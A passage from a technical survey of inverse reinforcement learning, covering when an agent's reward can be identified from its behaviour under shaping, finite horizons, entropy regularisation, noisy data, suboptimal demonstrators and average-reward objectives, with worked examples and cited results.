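−Σ μ0(s)Φ(s) + ((γ′ − γ)/γ) Σ (d(s) − μ0(s))Φ(s)

The extra term contains d(s), so it generally differs from policy to policy.

The rewards (1, 0, 2) for staying, going and state 2 show the effect. The earlier shaping at γ′ = 0.9, with a potential of 10 in state 2, turned them into (1, 9, 1). Changing the potential to −10 gives (1, −9, 3). An agent that discounts at 0.9 chooses to go under all three reward functions. For an agent that discounts at 0.5, staying is always worth 2, but going is worth 2 under the original reward, 10 under the first shaped version and −6 under the second. This agent is therefore indifferent under the original reward, chooses to go under the first shaped version and chooses to stay under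 the second. Shaping raises or lowers the value of going by 8, which is the size of the extra term, (0.4/0.5) × 10.

This check can't detect a potential that is constant across states, because d(s) always sums to 1/(1 − γ). It also can't detect any other potential whose discounted total the agent can't influence. For time-constant rewards on a finite horizon, a rank condition on occupancies makes the corresponding requirement precise.

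The mismatch matters to anyone who rewards progress with a bonus of Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), which is shaping at γ′ = 1. If the agent discounts at 0.99, the factor (γ′ − γ)/γ is only about 0.01, but the occupancies add up to 100, so the error need not be negligible. In the two-state world with a potential of 10 in state 2, the bonus raises the return from going by 10 at every discount factor.

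### Continuous motion

The slackness test does not require a finite set of states. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014) develop it for continuous control in *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*. A system with state x and control u moves according to a known law f(x,u), and cost builds up at a rate l(x,u) until the system reaches a target set. The controller chooses when to arrive, up to a time limit, and does not discount. The occupancy measure is then the expected time spent in each region of states and controls. It is finite because every motion ends, whereas an undiscounted motion that never ended would need time averages.

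The observer looks for a function v, which represents the remaining cost, such that l + grad v · f is never negative and is zero along the observed motions. Pauwels and colleagues allow a small error ε in these conditions. They prove that a cost meets the relaxed conditions for every ε > 0 exactly when the observed motions minimise it under some time limit longer than their average duration.

One exercise shows how a constraint can hide a preference. A particle on a line has to reach the origin at a speed u of at most 1, and its cost rate is 1 + αu²/2, with α unknown. If it travels at a constant speed below 1, α must be 2/u², so a speed of 0.5 gives α = 8. If it travels at the speed limit, every α from 0 to 2 fits its behaviour. No value of α fits if its speed varies.

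The counterpart of shaping is a cost of the form grad g · f, which adds up over a motion to g(end) − g(start). Pauwels and colleagues state that such a cost makes any observed motions optimal, but this is true only if g takes the same value at every permitted end point. If the particle may finish at −1 or at 1, and g is higher by 5 at 1, a motion that finishes at −1 has a total cost 5 lower than one from the same start that finishes at 1. The infinite-horizon discounted problem avoids this complication because the weight on the potential at the end shrinks to zero.

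To make the problem computable, the method restricts l and v to polynomials and replaces the occupancy measure with an average over n sampled points. For a fixed degree, the sampling error in the slackness condition shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. The degree must be limited because a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any data perfectly by being zero at every sampled point and positive elsewhere.

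In their simplest experiment, a particle leaves the interval from −1 to 1 as fast as possible, so the true cost is 1 per unit of time. With 100 samples, the solver found a very different cost with an almost perfect certificate. Other costs can make exactly the same motions optimal, as a cost rate of 2|x| does here, so the mismatch isn't a numerical failure. Adding a penalty on the size of the polynomial's coefficients, which favours polynomials with few terms, recovered the constant cost.

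In two-dimensional exit problems and a standard model of a wheeled robot, with 20 to 50 samples each, the method again recovered the right cost at some penalty strength, but never without a penalty. However, the true costs were all either constant or a plain sum of squares, the forms the penalty favours. The paper suggests choosing the penalty strength by cross-validation, but held-out motions from the same controller can't distinguish between two costs if the motions are optimal under both.

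### Estimating costs from short and noisy records

Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) return to discrete time and discounting in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, that the agent follows a deterministic policy, and that its start states cover the whole state space. Their method chooses the weights and V to minimise the average slack over the observed states and actions, while keeping the slack nonnegative everywhere and its integral over all states and actions at least 1.

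This last condition excludes a constant cost, which would make the slack zero everywhere. Shaped versions of the true cost still satisfy it, because a matching change in V leaves every slack unchanged, so only the choice of features can rule them out.

The observer doesn't need to estimate the discounted visit counts. A sum of non-negative terms with positive weights is zero only if every term is zero, whatever the weights are. So any measure that gives positive weight to the same states has the same solutions, and a few steps from many starting points can replace an infinitely long record. The discount factor still matters because it appears in the slack.

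Wang and colleagues prove that the observed behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost as the polynomial degree and the number of trajectories grow, which is what "consistent" means in the title. The weights converge to the true ones only if the features leave a single solution up to scale. The paper sets this condition aside but gives an example where it fails, in which never applying control is optimal for both a cost of u² and a cost of u⁴.

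In their test on an inverted pendulum, the true cost put weights of 100, 10 and 1 on the squares of the angle, the speed and the control. About 100 one-step samples reduced the error in the weights to roughly 5 per cent with low-degree polynomials and 2 per cent with higher-degree ones. More data did not help, because most of the remaining error came from the polynomial approximation. They also estimated a cost from slightly altered pendulums that started at angles between −2 and 2, and then started the test pendulum at 3. A controller built from the estimated cost did better than a neural network that copied the recorded actions. The result supports the case for recovering costs rather than copying actions, though the cost had only three unknown weights.

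Measurement error also biases the answer found by minimising the average slack, because an optimal action recorded slightly wrongly looks suboptimal, so even the true cost shows positive slack. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) correct for this in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*. With polynomials, the average slack depends on the data only through moments, such as the average of x². If the sensor adds independent noise with mean zero and a known variance of 0.01, the recorded average of x² is too high by 0.01, and the observer can subtract that amount. Similar corrections work for higher powers. The known dynamics give more equations relating the moments at one step to those at the next, and the method combines both sets of equations by weighted least squares.

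The new method also covers deterministic systems and agents that randomise. It requires a known noise distribution, for example from calibrating the sensor, and records long enough to include every region the agent would eventually visit. The paper proves that the moment estimates converge as data accumulate, but their limit may differ from the true moments by up to a constant times the error in approximating the dynamics. Removing this bias therefore requires better polynomials as well as more data.

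### Demonstrators who make mistakes

All the tests so far treat the agent as optimal. Kim and colleagues instead allow several demonstrators, who need not be optimal, and assume the observer has an upper bound ε on the return each one loses. They keep the rewards for which every demonstrator's gap is at most its ε, instead of zero. The bounds are meaningful only if the reward scale is fixed, since halving all rewards halves every loss. They therefore use non-negative rewards that sum to 1 over all states and actions, and multiply occupancies by 1 − γ.

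The coin-flipping agent shows how much a poor demonstrator can reveal. At γ = 0.9, on this scale, staying forever earns x and going at once earns 0.1y + 0.9z. The coin-flipper earns one eleventh of the first amount plus ten elevenths of the second. Suppose the observer knows that the agent loses at most 0.1. If going is better, the agent loses one eleventh of the difference, which is at most 0.08, so the bound rules out no rewards in this case. If staying is better, it loses ten elevenths of the difference, so the difference is at most 0.11. The observer therefore learns that the margin 0.1y + 0.9z − x is at least −0.11. If the agent had always gone, and the observer had known it was optimal, the observer would have learned that the margin is at least 0.

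Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards. To measure what is left, Kim and colleagues ask how much return the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. They prove two bounds on this loss, both on the assumption that the declared values of ε don't exclude the rewards they are trying to recover:

- The loss is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies is close to the optimal occupancies and their declared losses are small.
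- The loss can also be small when no demonstrator is nearly optimal. For every wrong reward there then has to be a demonstrator whose declared bound is almost tight under some right reward, and who falls further behind the optimal policy as the reward moves towards the wrong one.

A constant reward counts as a success by this measure, because the optimal policy loses nothing under it. The method therefore recovers the set of rewards that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour would leave possible, not the true reward. To pick a single reward, the authors choose the one that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a policy known to be worse, such as random action.

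They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, at γ = 0.95. A demonstrator who didn't know a portal ignored it. In one set of runs the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on, so that the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table gives the average loss of the optimal policy under the recovered reward, compared with a maximum-entropy method:

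| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more informative because every demonstrator in them performed poorly. The maximum-entropy method gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past any given portal.

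Kim and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems with five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. They scored the learned model by how often it ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one. The score rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, worse than the 0.5 that a constant reward would get.

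In practice, someone has to supply the bounds. If they are unknown, the authors suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

### Where the agent never goes

Complementary slackness is a strong condition only on the states and actions that the agent visits. In a state the agent never reaches, V only needs to be at least as large as the true value, so a reward can pass even if the policy would choose badly there.

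Kim and colleagues propose a penalty that pushes the slack above zero for state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited. For an agent that always goes to state 2, this requires a strictly positive margin, which rules out the constant reward. Using the penalty means assuming that demonstrators avoided those actions because they were bad, but with few trajectories, they may just not have tried them yet.

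A related weakness affects methods, such as IQ-Learn, that look for a Q function whose policy reproduces the observed occupancies. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, do not count these methods among those that fit the Bellman equation. The two-state world shows how a Q function can reproduce the occupancies without fitting that equation. Suppose an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 goes with probability 0.8, and the observer knows that the reward in state 2 is zero. The occupancies depend only on the difference between Q(1, go) and Q(1, stay), which must be 1.386. State 2 has a single action, so any value of Q(2) reproduces them.

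The Bellman equation for state 2 is Q(2) = 0 + 0.9Q(2), which requires Q(2) = 0. If the method returns Q(2) = 5, the error in that equation is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The reward for going from state 1, where the agent makes its choice, is also wrong. It is calculated as Q(1, go) − 0.9Q(2), so for any given Q(1, go) it comes out 4.5 too low. Kang and colleagues avoid this by minimising the Bellman error together with the mismatch in action probabilities, and by assuming that the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state.

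## Recovering a reward that stays the same over a finite horizon

If the reward can change from step to step, an observer who knows the agent's finite-horizon policy can still freely choose a whole value function for every step. Requiring the reward to stay the same leaves far less freedom, because the agent's policy changes as fewer steps remain to plan for, and a single reward function has to fit its behaviour at every step.

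### The step at which a strictly optimal agent switches

In the two-state world, let the reward be 0 for staying in state 1, −c for moving to state 2, and b for each later step in state 2, with no terminal reward. Setting the reward for staying in state 1 to 0 only fixes the additive constant. Suppose the agent moves to state 2 whenever it has four or more steps left and stays in state 1 whenever it has three or fewer.

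With n steps left, going at once earns

−c + b(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

and staying to the end earns 0. The agent stays with three steps left, so c is at least b(γ + γ²). It goes with four steps left, so c is at most b(γ + γ² + γ³). Together these inequalities imply that b is not negative, and the agent's other decisions add nothing to them. With fewer than three steps left, going is even less attractive. With more than four, waiting one step before going saves (1 − γ)c but loses γb, and the second inequality already makes the loss at least as large as the saving.

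If b is positive, the ratio c/b therefore lies in a known interval:

| Discount factor | Lowest c/b | Highest c/b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

On an infinite horizon with γ = 0.9, the agent goes whenever c/b is at most 9, so seeing it go shows only that c/b ≤ 9. The finite-horizon switch gives a much tighter upper bound and also a lower bound. Both bounds depend on the reward being constant. If the cost could vary, it might have been almost zero until three steps before the end and then very high.

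As on an infinite horizon, the observer can't determine the scale of b and c or rule out b = c = 0. The observer also has to see both decisions. An agent that starts with ten steps left goes immediately, so it never shows what it would have done in state 1 with three steps left. The observer needs to watch the agent start with different numbers of steps left, or know the whole policy.

### Two steps with an entropy-regularised agent

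An entropy-regularised agent's behaviour again reveals more about the reward. In the earlier example, the rewards are 1 for staying, 0 for going and 2 for each step in state 2. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and no terminal reward, this agent goes with probability 0.269 when it has one step left and 0.406 when it has two.

With one step left, only the immediate reward matters, so the log-odds of going, log(0.269/0.731) = −1, equal y − x, the reward for going minus the reward for staying. On an infinite horizon, the policy didn't even determine the sign of this difference.

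With two steps left, the log-odds are −0.382. They equal y − x plus 0.9 times the value of state 2 minus that of state 1 with one step left. The observer already knows that y = x − 1, so this difference in value is 0.618/0.9 = 0.687. With one step left, state 2 is worth z and state 1 is worth log(eˣ + eʸ) = x + 0.313, so z = x + 1. The observer has recovered the three rewards, including their scale, up to an additive constant.

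### Deterministic environments

Whether this works in a larger environment depends on which paths the agent can take through it. For deterministic environments, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) divides the task into two steps. The observer first works out the total reward of each path, then tries to split these totals into rewards for individual states and actions.

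With one starting state, the first part always succeeds. At γ = 1 and λ = 1, the agent follows each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the difference between two paths' totals is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. The paper keeps this formula for γ < 1 by leaving the entropy bonus undiscounted. If the agent also discounts its entropy bonuses, as Cao and colleagues assume, the observer can still find the differences by multiplying the log-probability of the action at each time t by γᵗ before summing along each path.

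The second part is a set of linear equations. At γ = 1, their matrix has one row per path and one column per state-action pair, and each entry counts how often the path uses the pair. Multiplying this matrix by the unknown rewards gives the path totals. The observer can recover the rewards up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix equals the number of state-action pairs. In the two-state world with two decisions, the paths are stay–stay, stay–go and go–remain. Their rows are (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which are linearly independent.

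Kim, Shiragur and colleagues also give a condition that doesn't require listing the paths. It uses a graph with a node for every state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can come next. They prove that if there is a starting node from which the agent can reach every node in exactly T₀ moves, then the reward is identified up to a constant at every horizon of at least 2T₀. In the two-state world T₀ is 2, and they count horizons from zero, so the guarantee begins at five decisions. The matrix shows that two decisions are enough, so the bound can be quite loose.

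When every node is reachable from every other, some such T₀ exists exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the agent in place is enough, because it creates a cycle of length 1. Testing for aperiodicity takes time proportional to the number of arrows. In the paper's example, a neuroscientist wants to infer what a mouse values from its movements through a maze with cheeses and traps. The paper's advice is to build the maze so that the mouse can stay still. This assumes that the mouse values the cheese equally throughout, which is doubtful once it has eaten some.

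Even the first part can fail when transitions are random. Suppose every action takes the agent to a state drawn uniformly at random, and one state gives 10 more reward than the others whatever the agent does there. The agent can't affect how often it visits that state, so it chooses its actions uniformly at random, as it would under a constant reward. Paths through the better state have higher total reward but are no more likely. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues left open which random environments allow the reward to be identified.

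### Full access and full action-rank

Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random environments and to any known terminal reward. They fix a starting state s₀ and a horizon of T decisions, and state two conditions for an environment with N states:

- **Full access:** an agent choosing actions at random from s₀ could be in any of the N states at its last decision.
- **Full action-rank:** each sequence of actions produces a list of expected discounted visits to the N states, which is its occupancy measure added up over actions. Among these lists, N are linearly independent.

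They prove in Theorem 3 that observations over T steps can identify the reward up to a constant only if the environment has full access at horizon T or some longer one. A state the agent can never reach could have any reward. So could a starting state to which it can never return, because the agent collects that reward once whatever it does next. In Theorem 4, they prove that, given full access, full action-rank at horizon T is sufficient for identification, and that without full action-rank the reward remains ambiguous.

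The proof starts at the last decision. Let g be the terminal reward and v the unknown value function at time T − 1. The formula for the consistent set gives

r(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π_{T−1}(a|s) − γE[g(s′)]

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except v. Since the reward does not change over time, this expression gives the reward at every step, so there are N unknowns in total instead of N per step.

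At an earlier time t, the same reward must also equal V_t(s) + λ log π_t(a|s) − γE[V_{t+1}(s′)]. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

V_t(s) = v(s) + λ log[π_{T−1}(a|s)/π_t(a|s)] + γE[V_{t+1}(s′) − g(s′)]

This holds for every action a, since every action has positive probability.

Now choose a sequence of actions and start from V_0(s₀). Use the equation to replace V_0 by an expression containing V_1, then replace V_1, and continue to the end. Each visit to state s at time t contributes γᵗv(s), and the observer can compute all the other terms from the policy, the environment and g. The result is

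V_0(s₀) = known number + Σ d(s)v(s)

where d(s) is the occupancy of s under the chosen actions. The left-hand side is the same for every sequence. Each sequence therefore supplies a linear equation in the same N unknowns, with occupancies as coefficients, and N independent equations determine v for any given V_0(s₀). The observer doesn't know V_0(s₀), but this does no harm. For every sequence the occupancies add up to 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹, so raising V_0(s₀) raises v by the same amount in every state, which only adds a constant to the reward.

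If fewer than N equations are independent, some non-constant function h of the state satisfies Σ d(s)h(s) = 0 for every sequence, so v + h satisfies the same equations as v. In a deterministic environment, adding h to the reward therefore does not change the agent's behaviour.

In a random environment, this half of the theorem is too strict if "sequence" means a fixed list of actions. Suppose that from a starting state S, the agent moves to A or B with equal probability, and from either it can stay or return to S. With three decisions, only the second action affects which states the agent visits, so fixed lists give two equations for three unknowns. But the observer sees separately whether the agent stays or returns in A and in B, and can recover both v(A) − v(S) and v(B) − v(S) from how each choice changes between the second and third decisions. To correct the condition, each entry in the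 sequence must be a rule that can prescribe different actions in different states. A footnote in the paper allows actions to be redefined in this way, and the rank is then three.

For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues derive horizons that are long enough for any γ above zero. Let d be the largest number of moves needed to reach any state from the start. If the agent can stay in the starting state, d + 1 steps are enough. If it can follow two cycles from the start of coprime lengths R and R′, d + RR′ steps are enough. In the two-state world d is 1, so d + 1 gives the two steps used above.

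The same horizons work in a random environment if, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states. The observer can then combine the actions' equations to get the equation for a move that always reaches a chosen next state. For example, suppose one action leads to the left-hand room with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, and both otherwise lead to the right-hand room. Subtracting 1/7 of the second action's equation from 8/7 of the first's gives the equation for a move that always leads left. If the probabilities were 0.50 and 0.49, the weights would be 51 and −50, and small errors in the estimated policy would become very large.

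### Why the terminal reward has to be known

If the observer doesn't know the terminal reward g, optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward, however long the horizon is. We can shape the reward at every step with any function Φ of the state and subtract Φ from g. The new reward is still constant over time, and it leads to the same policy because the added terms cancel as they do on an infinite horizon.

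In the two-state world at γ = 0.9, the rewards (1, 0, 2) with no terminal reward therefore lead to the same decisions, with any number of steps left, as the shaped rewards (1, 9, 1) with a penalty of 10 for ending in state 2. An observer who knows there is no such penalty can reject the shaped rewards, because those rewards would make going far more attractive than staying with one step left.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a terminal reward of zero, so the potential in their theorem on time-varying rewards must be zero after the last step. This assumption is natural in a game that stops, but less so for a taxi driver's shift, because the driver may care about finishing near home. An observer who ignored this could attribute the late trips towards home to a preference for those streets.

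### Three states and seven steps

Cao and colleagues illustrate the rank condition with an environment in which no action keeps the agent in place. From A it can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. Starting in A, it can complete a cycle in two or three moves. Every state is at most one move from A, so the guaranteed horizon is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

Three of the possible paths give these visits to A, B and C:

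| Path | Visits at γ = 1 | Discounted visits at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3, 2, 2 | 1.141, 0.281, 0.563 |
| A B A C B A B | 3, 3, 1 | 1.281, 0.578, 0.125 |
| A B A B A B A | 4, 3, 0 | 1.328, 0.656, 0 |

At γ = 1 the determinant of the three rows is −7, so the rows are independent and the reward is identified. At γ = 0.5 the determinant is about −0.0058, so the reward is still identified. Part of the drop in size comes from the smaller row totals, but even with each row scaled to sum to 1, the size falls from 0.0204 at γ = 1 to 0.00074 at γ = 0.5. The discounted equations are much closer to being linearly dependent because every path starts in A and the first visit carries about half the total weight.

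A small determinant suggests that estimation will be difficult. Cao and colleagues point out that estimated policies always contain errors, so the observer needs a system of equations that is well-conditioned as well as solvable. In this example, though, the determinants overstate how much discounting hurts estimation. The known numbers in the equations also give later decisions less weight, so errors in those decisions shrink along with the coefficients.

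Solving the example directly gives a fairer measure. The agent only has a choice in A. Take λ = 1 and no terminal reward, and let Lₙ be the log of the ratio between its probabilities of choosing B and C with n steps left. Then:

- L₁ = r(A, to B) − r(A, to C)
- L₂ − L₁ = γ[r(B) − r(C)]
- L₃ − L₂ = γ²[U − r(B)]

Here U is the value of being in A with one step left, which equals r(A, to C) + log(1 + exp(L₁)). These three equations give all four rewards up to a constant. To compare the rewards for leaving A with the reward in B, the observer has to divide by γ², which magnifies errors when γ is below 1. An error of 0.1 in L₃ − L₂ causes an error of 0.1 in that comparison at γ = 1, 0.4 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.1.

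This environment also needs fewer than seven steps. At γ = 1 five are enough, since the paths ABABA, ABACB and ACBAC give the independent rows (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2). Four are not enough, because ABAC and ACBA have the same visit counts and the only other path is ABAB. With γ strictly between 0 and 1, four steps are enough, because ABAC and ACBA make the same visits at different times and discounting gives those visits different weights. Discounting can therefore make an otherwise unidentifiable reward identifiable, although the determinant has size γ⁵(1 − γ⁴), which is only 0.029 at γ = 0.5.

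### Periodic environments

Longer observation doesn't help if the environment forces the agent to visit groups of states in a fixed rotation. For example, someone might spend every other day at home and the days between at one of two offices. Their choice of office shows which one they prefer, but not how much they like being at home, because nothing they do changes the number of days they spend there.

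Cao and colleagues construct the alternative rewards in their proof of Theorem 3. When the lengths of all the cycles share a common factor greater than 1, the states divide into classes that the agent visits in order. Adding c to the rewards in one class and subtracting c/γ from those in the next leaves behaviour unchanged. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the reward is 0 at home and 3 and 1 at the two offices. Taking c = 2 changes these to 2 at home and −1 and −3 at the offices. The person gains 2 at home and loses 4 a day later, which discounting reduces to 2, so the changes cancel.

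The subtraction keeps the total return over each home-and-office pair the same, but the policy would be unchanged without it. The agent's choices don't affect when it visits each class, so adding any number to the rewards of one class alone changes the return of every available action by the same amount. With a period of p, this leaves the observer with at least p unknown constants, one for each class. If the person could sometimes spend a second day at home, the observer could learn what home is worth to them from whether they stayed or left.

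The same problem arises on a grid where an agent has to move up, down, left or right at every step. The agent alternates between black and white squares, as on a chessboard, so an observer can't tell whether it prefers black squares. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) tested a 5 × 5 grid with a horizon of 15, in which the chosen move succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the agent otherwise moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. They could identify the reward up to a constant from every starting cell, but not after they removed the chance of staying in place.

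They also built a wall that forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to travel up the left-hand column before it could go anywhere else. The rewards in that column could then take any values. This grid isn't periodic, but the cause is similar, since the agent has to pass through those cells whatever the reward is.

### Testing whether the reward is constant

Checking the full action-rank condition by listing action sequences is impractical. With four actions and 15 steps, 4¹⁴ sequences (about 268 million) can differ in the states they visit. Shehab and colleagues treat the reward and each step's value function as unknowns in a single linear system, using only the states the agent can reach at each time. The 5 × 5 grid gives 475 unknowns and at most 1,500 equations. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the system's solutions allow the reward to vary in only one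 direction. The test runs in polynomial time and covers the random environments that Kim, Shiragur and colleagues left open.

The same system can be used to test the assumption of a constant reward, because most time-varying policies can't come from one. In the two-state world, the probability of going was 0.269 with one step left and 0.406 with two, which determined the rewards up to a constant. These rewards imply a probability of 0.497 with three steps left. If the agent goes 80 per cent of the time with three steps left, no constant reward fits, and the observer has to give up that assumption or another, such as the assumed discount factor.

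If the test fails, the reward may still have changed only a few times. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that finds the smallest number of changes consistent with a policy. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending a stretch of constant reward until no single reward fits it, and then starts a new stretch. This greedy approach minimises the number of changes because any reward that fits a stretch also fits every shorter stretch inside it.

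The argument also requires that whether a constant reward fits a stretch doesn't depend on the value function at the stretch's end. This is true, but the published proof alters only the last reward in the stretch, which would stop the reward being constant. Shaping the reward at every step instead, as in the argument about terminal rewards, can match any final values and keeps the reward constant. So an observer can test for a constant reward without knowing the terminal reward, but must know the terminal reward to recover the constant one.

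The authors tried the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, a horizon of 50 and a reward that changed at five random times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes for each of ten reward functions. They then estimated the policy from recorded trajectories and allowed for sampling error. In the table, a score of 1 means the algorithm divided the horizon correctly, and 0 is the average score for random labelling.

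| Trajectories | Changes found (true number 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The method needs so many trajectories because it estimates a separate policy for each of the 1,250 combinations of cell and time. If the 200,000 trajectories were spread evenly over the cells, each combination would have 8,000 observations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses a confidence level of 0.9999. At that level, 8,000 observations would leave the log-probability of an action chosen a fifth of the time uncertain by about 0.14. The changes in reward were random amounts between zero and a limit that ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, so many were too small to detect. With less data, the algorithm therefore found too few changes and never found too many.

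An observer who assumes a constant reward can combine observations from different times instead of estimating every policy separately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse a method that fits the reward directly, as a weighted sum of known features, and doesn't require the agent to visit every state. They prove that the squared error in the weights, scaled by the curvature of the fitting problem, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n trajectories. Curvature measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move in a given direction, and it is zero in exactly the directions that behaviour can't identify. In a deterministic environment with a correct model, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature needs roughly a hundred times as many trajectories for the same accuracy. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how many trajectories a grid like the one above would need.

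## Recovering rewards when the future is not discounted

An agent that does not discount may maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its total reward until a task ends, or its average reward over an endless future. An observer has to know which, because the same policy can imply different rewards in each case.

### A fixed number of steps

On a finite horizon, the earlier formulas hold with γ = 1, but a constant potential has a different effect. Shaping with Φ = c in every state adds γc − c to each reward. With discounting, adding a constant to the reward is therefore a special case of shaping. For example, γ = 0.9 and c = −50 adds 5 per step. At γ = 1 the two terms cancel, so a constant potential leaves the reward unchanged. If the reward function is the same at every time step and the observer doesn't know the terminal reward, shaping then has n − 1 free parameters instead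 of n, and adding a constant to the reward provides the remaining one.

### Totals that run until a task ends

Without discounting or a fixed horizon, the total reward may be infinite. In the two-state world with rewards of 1 for staying, 0 for going and 2 for each step in state 2, staying forever and going at once both earn an infinite total, so comparing totals can't explain why an agent would prefer one.

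Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a condition that prevents infinite total rewards: every policy, from every state, eventually reaches a terminal state with probability 1. In a finite environment, this means that for some number of steps n and some p > 0, the episode ends within n steps with probability at least p, whatever the agent does and wherever it starts. If m is the largest absolute reward, the agent can gain or lose at most mn in each block of n steps. The probability of reaching each block is at most 1 − p times the probability of reaching the previous one, so the expected total has magnitude at most mn/p. Conversely, if the episode has a positive probability of never ending under some policy, a reward of 1 on every step gives that policy an infinite expected total.

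Some reward functions can still have usable totals in an endless environment. With rewards of −1 for staying, −3 for going and 0 in state 2, going earns a total of −3 and staying forever earns minus infinity. But an observer who doesn't know the reward can't count on this, so the guarantee of usable totals has to come from the environment.

When every policy eventually ends the episode, the formula for the consistent set holds with γ = 1 and a value of zero in the terminal state. Adding a constant to every reward can then change which policy is optimal. Suppose an agent can leave, which ends the episode, or wait, which ends it half the time. If leaving gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0, the agent leaves. If 5 is added to both rewards, leaving gives 6, but always waiting gives an expected total of 10, because the episode lasts two steps on average. An observer who sees the agent leave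 can therefore rule out the second reward function. A constant potential on the non-terminal states still doesn't change the optimal policy, because it cancels between steps and subtracts the same amount from every episode at the end.

### The average reward and relative values

As Skalse and Abate note, if all episodes have the same length, maximising the average reward per step is the same as maximising the total. Over an endless future, the average becomes a separate objective. Let g be the highest long-run average the agent can achieve, and suppose for now that it doesn't depend on the starting state. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual sufficient condition for this, which is that the environment is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other.

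Since g is the same everywhere, we need the relative value h(s) to tell which states are better. It is the total, over all steps, of the agent's reward minus g when it starts from s. Only differences in h between states matter, as *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out for the values of a given policy.

We can derive the consistent set from the discounted one by writing the value function as v(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s), where the first term is the value of receiving g on every step. Substituting this into r = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − A(s,a) gives

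r(s,a) = g + h(s) − γE[h(s′)] − A(s,a)

because g/(1 − γ) − γg/(1 − γ) = g. Letting γ tend to 1 gives the average-reward version:

r(s,a) = g + h(s) − E[h(s′)] − A(s,a)

As before, the shortfall A is never negative, and it is zero for the actions the agent takes.

For a given reward in a finite environment, the true discounted values have this form apart from an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. In the two-state world with rewards (1, 0, 2), the error is zero when γ is at least one half. States 1 and 2 have values 18 and 20 at γ = 0.9, and 198 and 200 at γ = 0.99. Both values grow without limit as γ approaches 1, but state 1 is always worth 2 less than state 2, so g = 2, h(1) = −2 and h(2) = 0. The formula then gives 2 for each step in state 2, 2 − 2 − 0 = 0 for going, and 2 − A for staying, which equals 1 when the shortfall A is 1.

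With n states and k actions in each, the observer can choose g, n relative values and n(k − 1) shortfalls for a deterministic policy. Adding the same number to every h does not change the rewards, so only nk of these numbers are free, as many as in the discounted case. When γ was below 1, shaping could add a constant to every reward. Without discounting, g adds that constant instead.

For an entropy-regularised agent, λ log π(a|s) replaces −A(s,a), and n free numbers remain. Suppose the agent goes with probability 0.8 and λ = 1. Let x be the reward for staying, y the reward for going and z the reward for each step in state 2. At γ = 0.9, the policy fixes 0.1y + 0.9z − x at 1.587. In the limit as γ → 1, it fixes z − x at 1.609 and places no restriction on y.

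### What the average hides

The formula leaves out some rewards that are consistent with a strictly average-optimal policy. An agent that tosses a coin in state 1 to decide whether to stay or go will eventually reach state 2, so its average reward is z. With rewards (1, 0, 2) this is the best possible average, even though the agent sometimes stays, which has a shortfall of 1, and an agent that waited a million steps before going would also achieve it.

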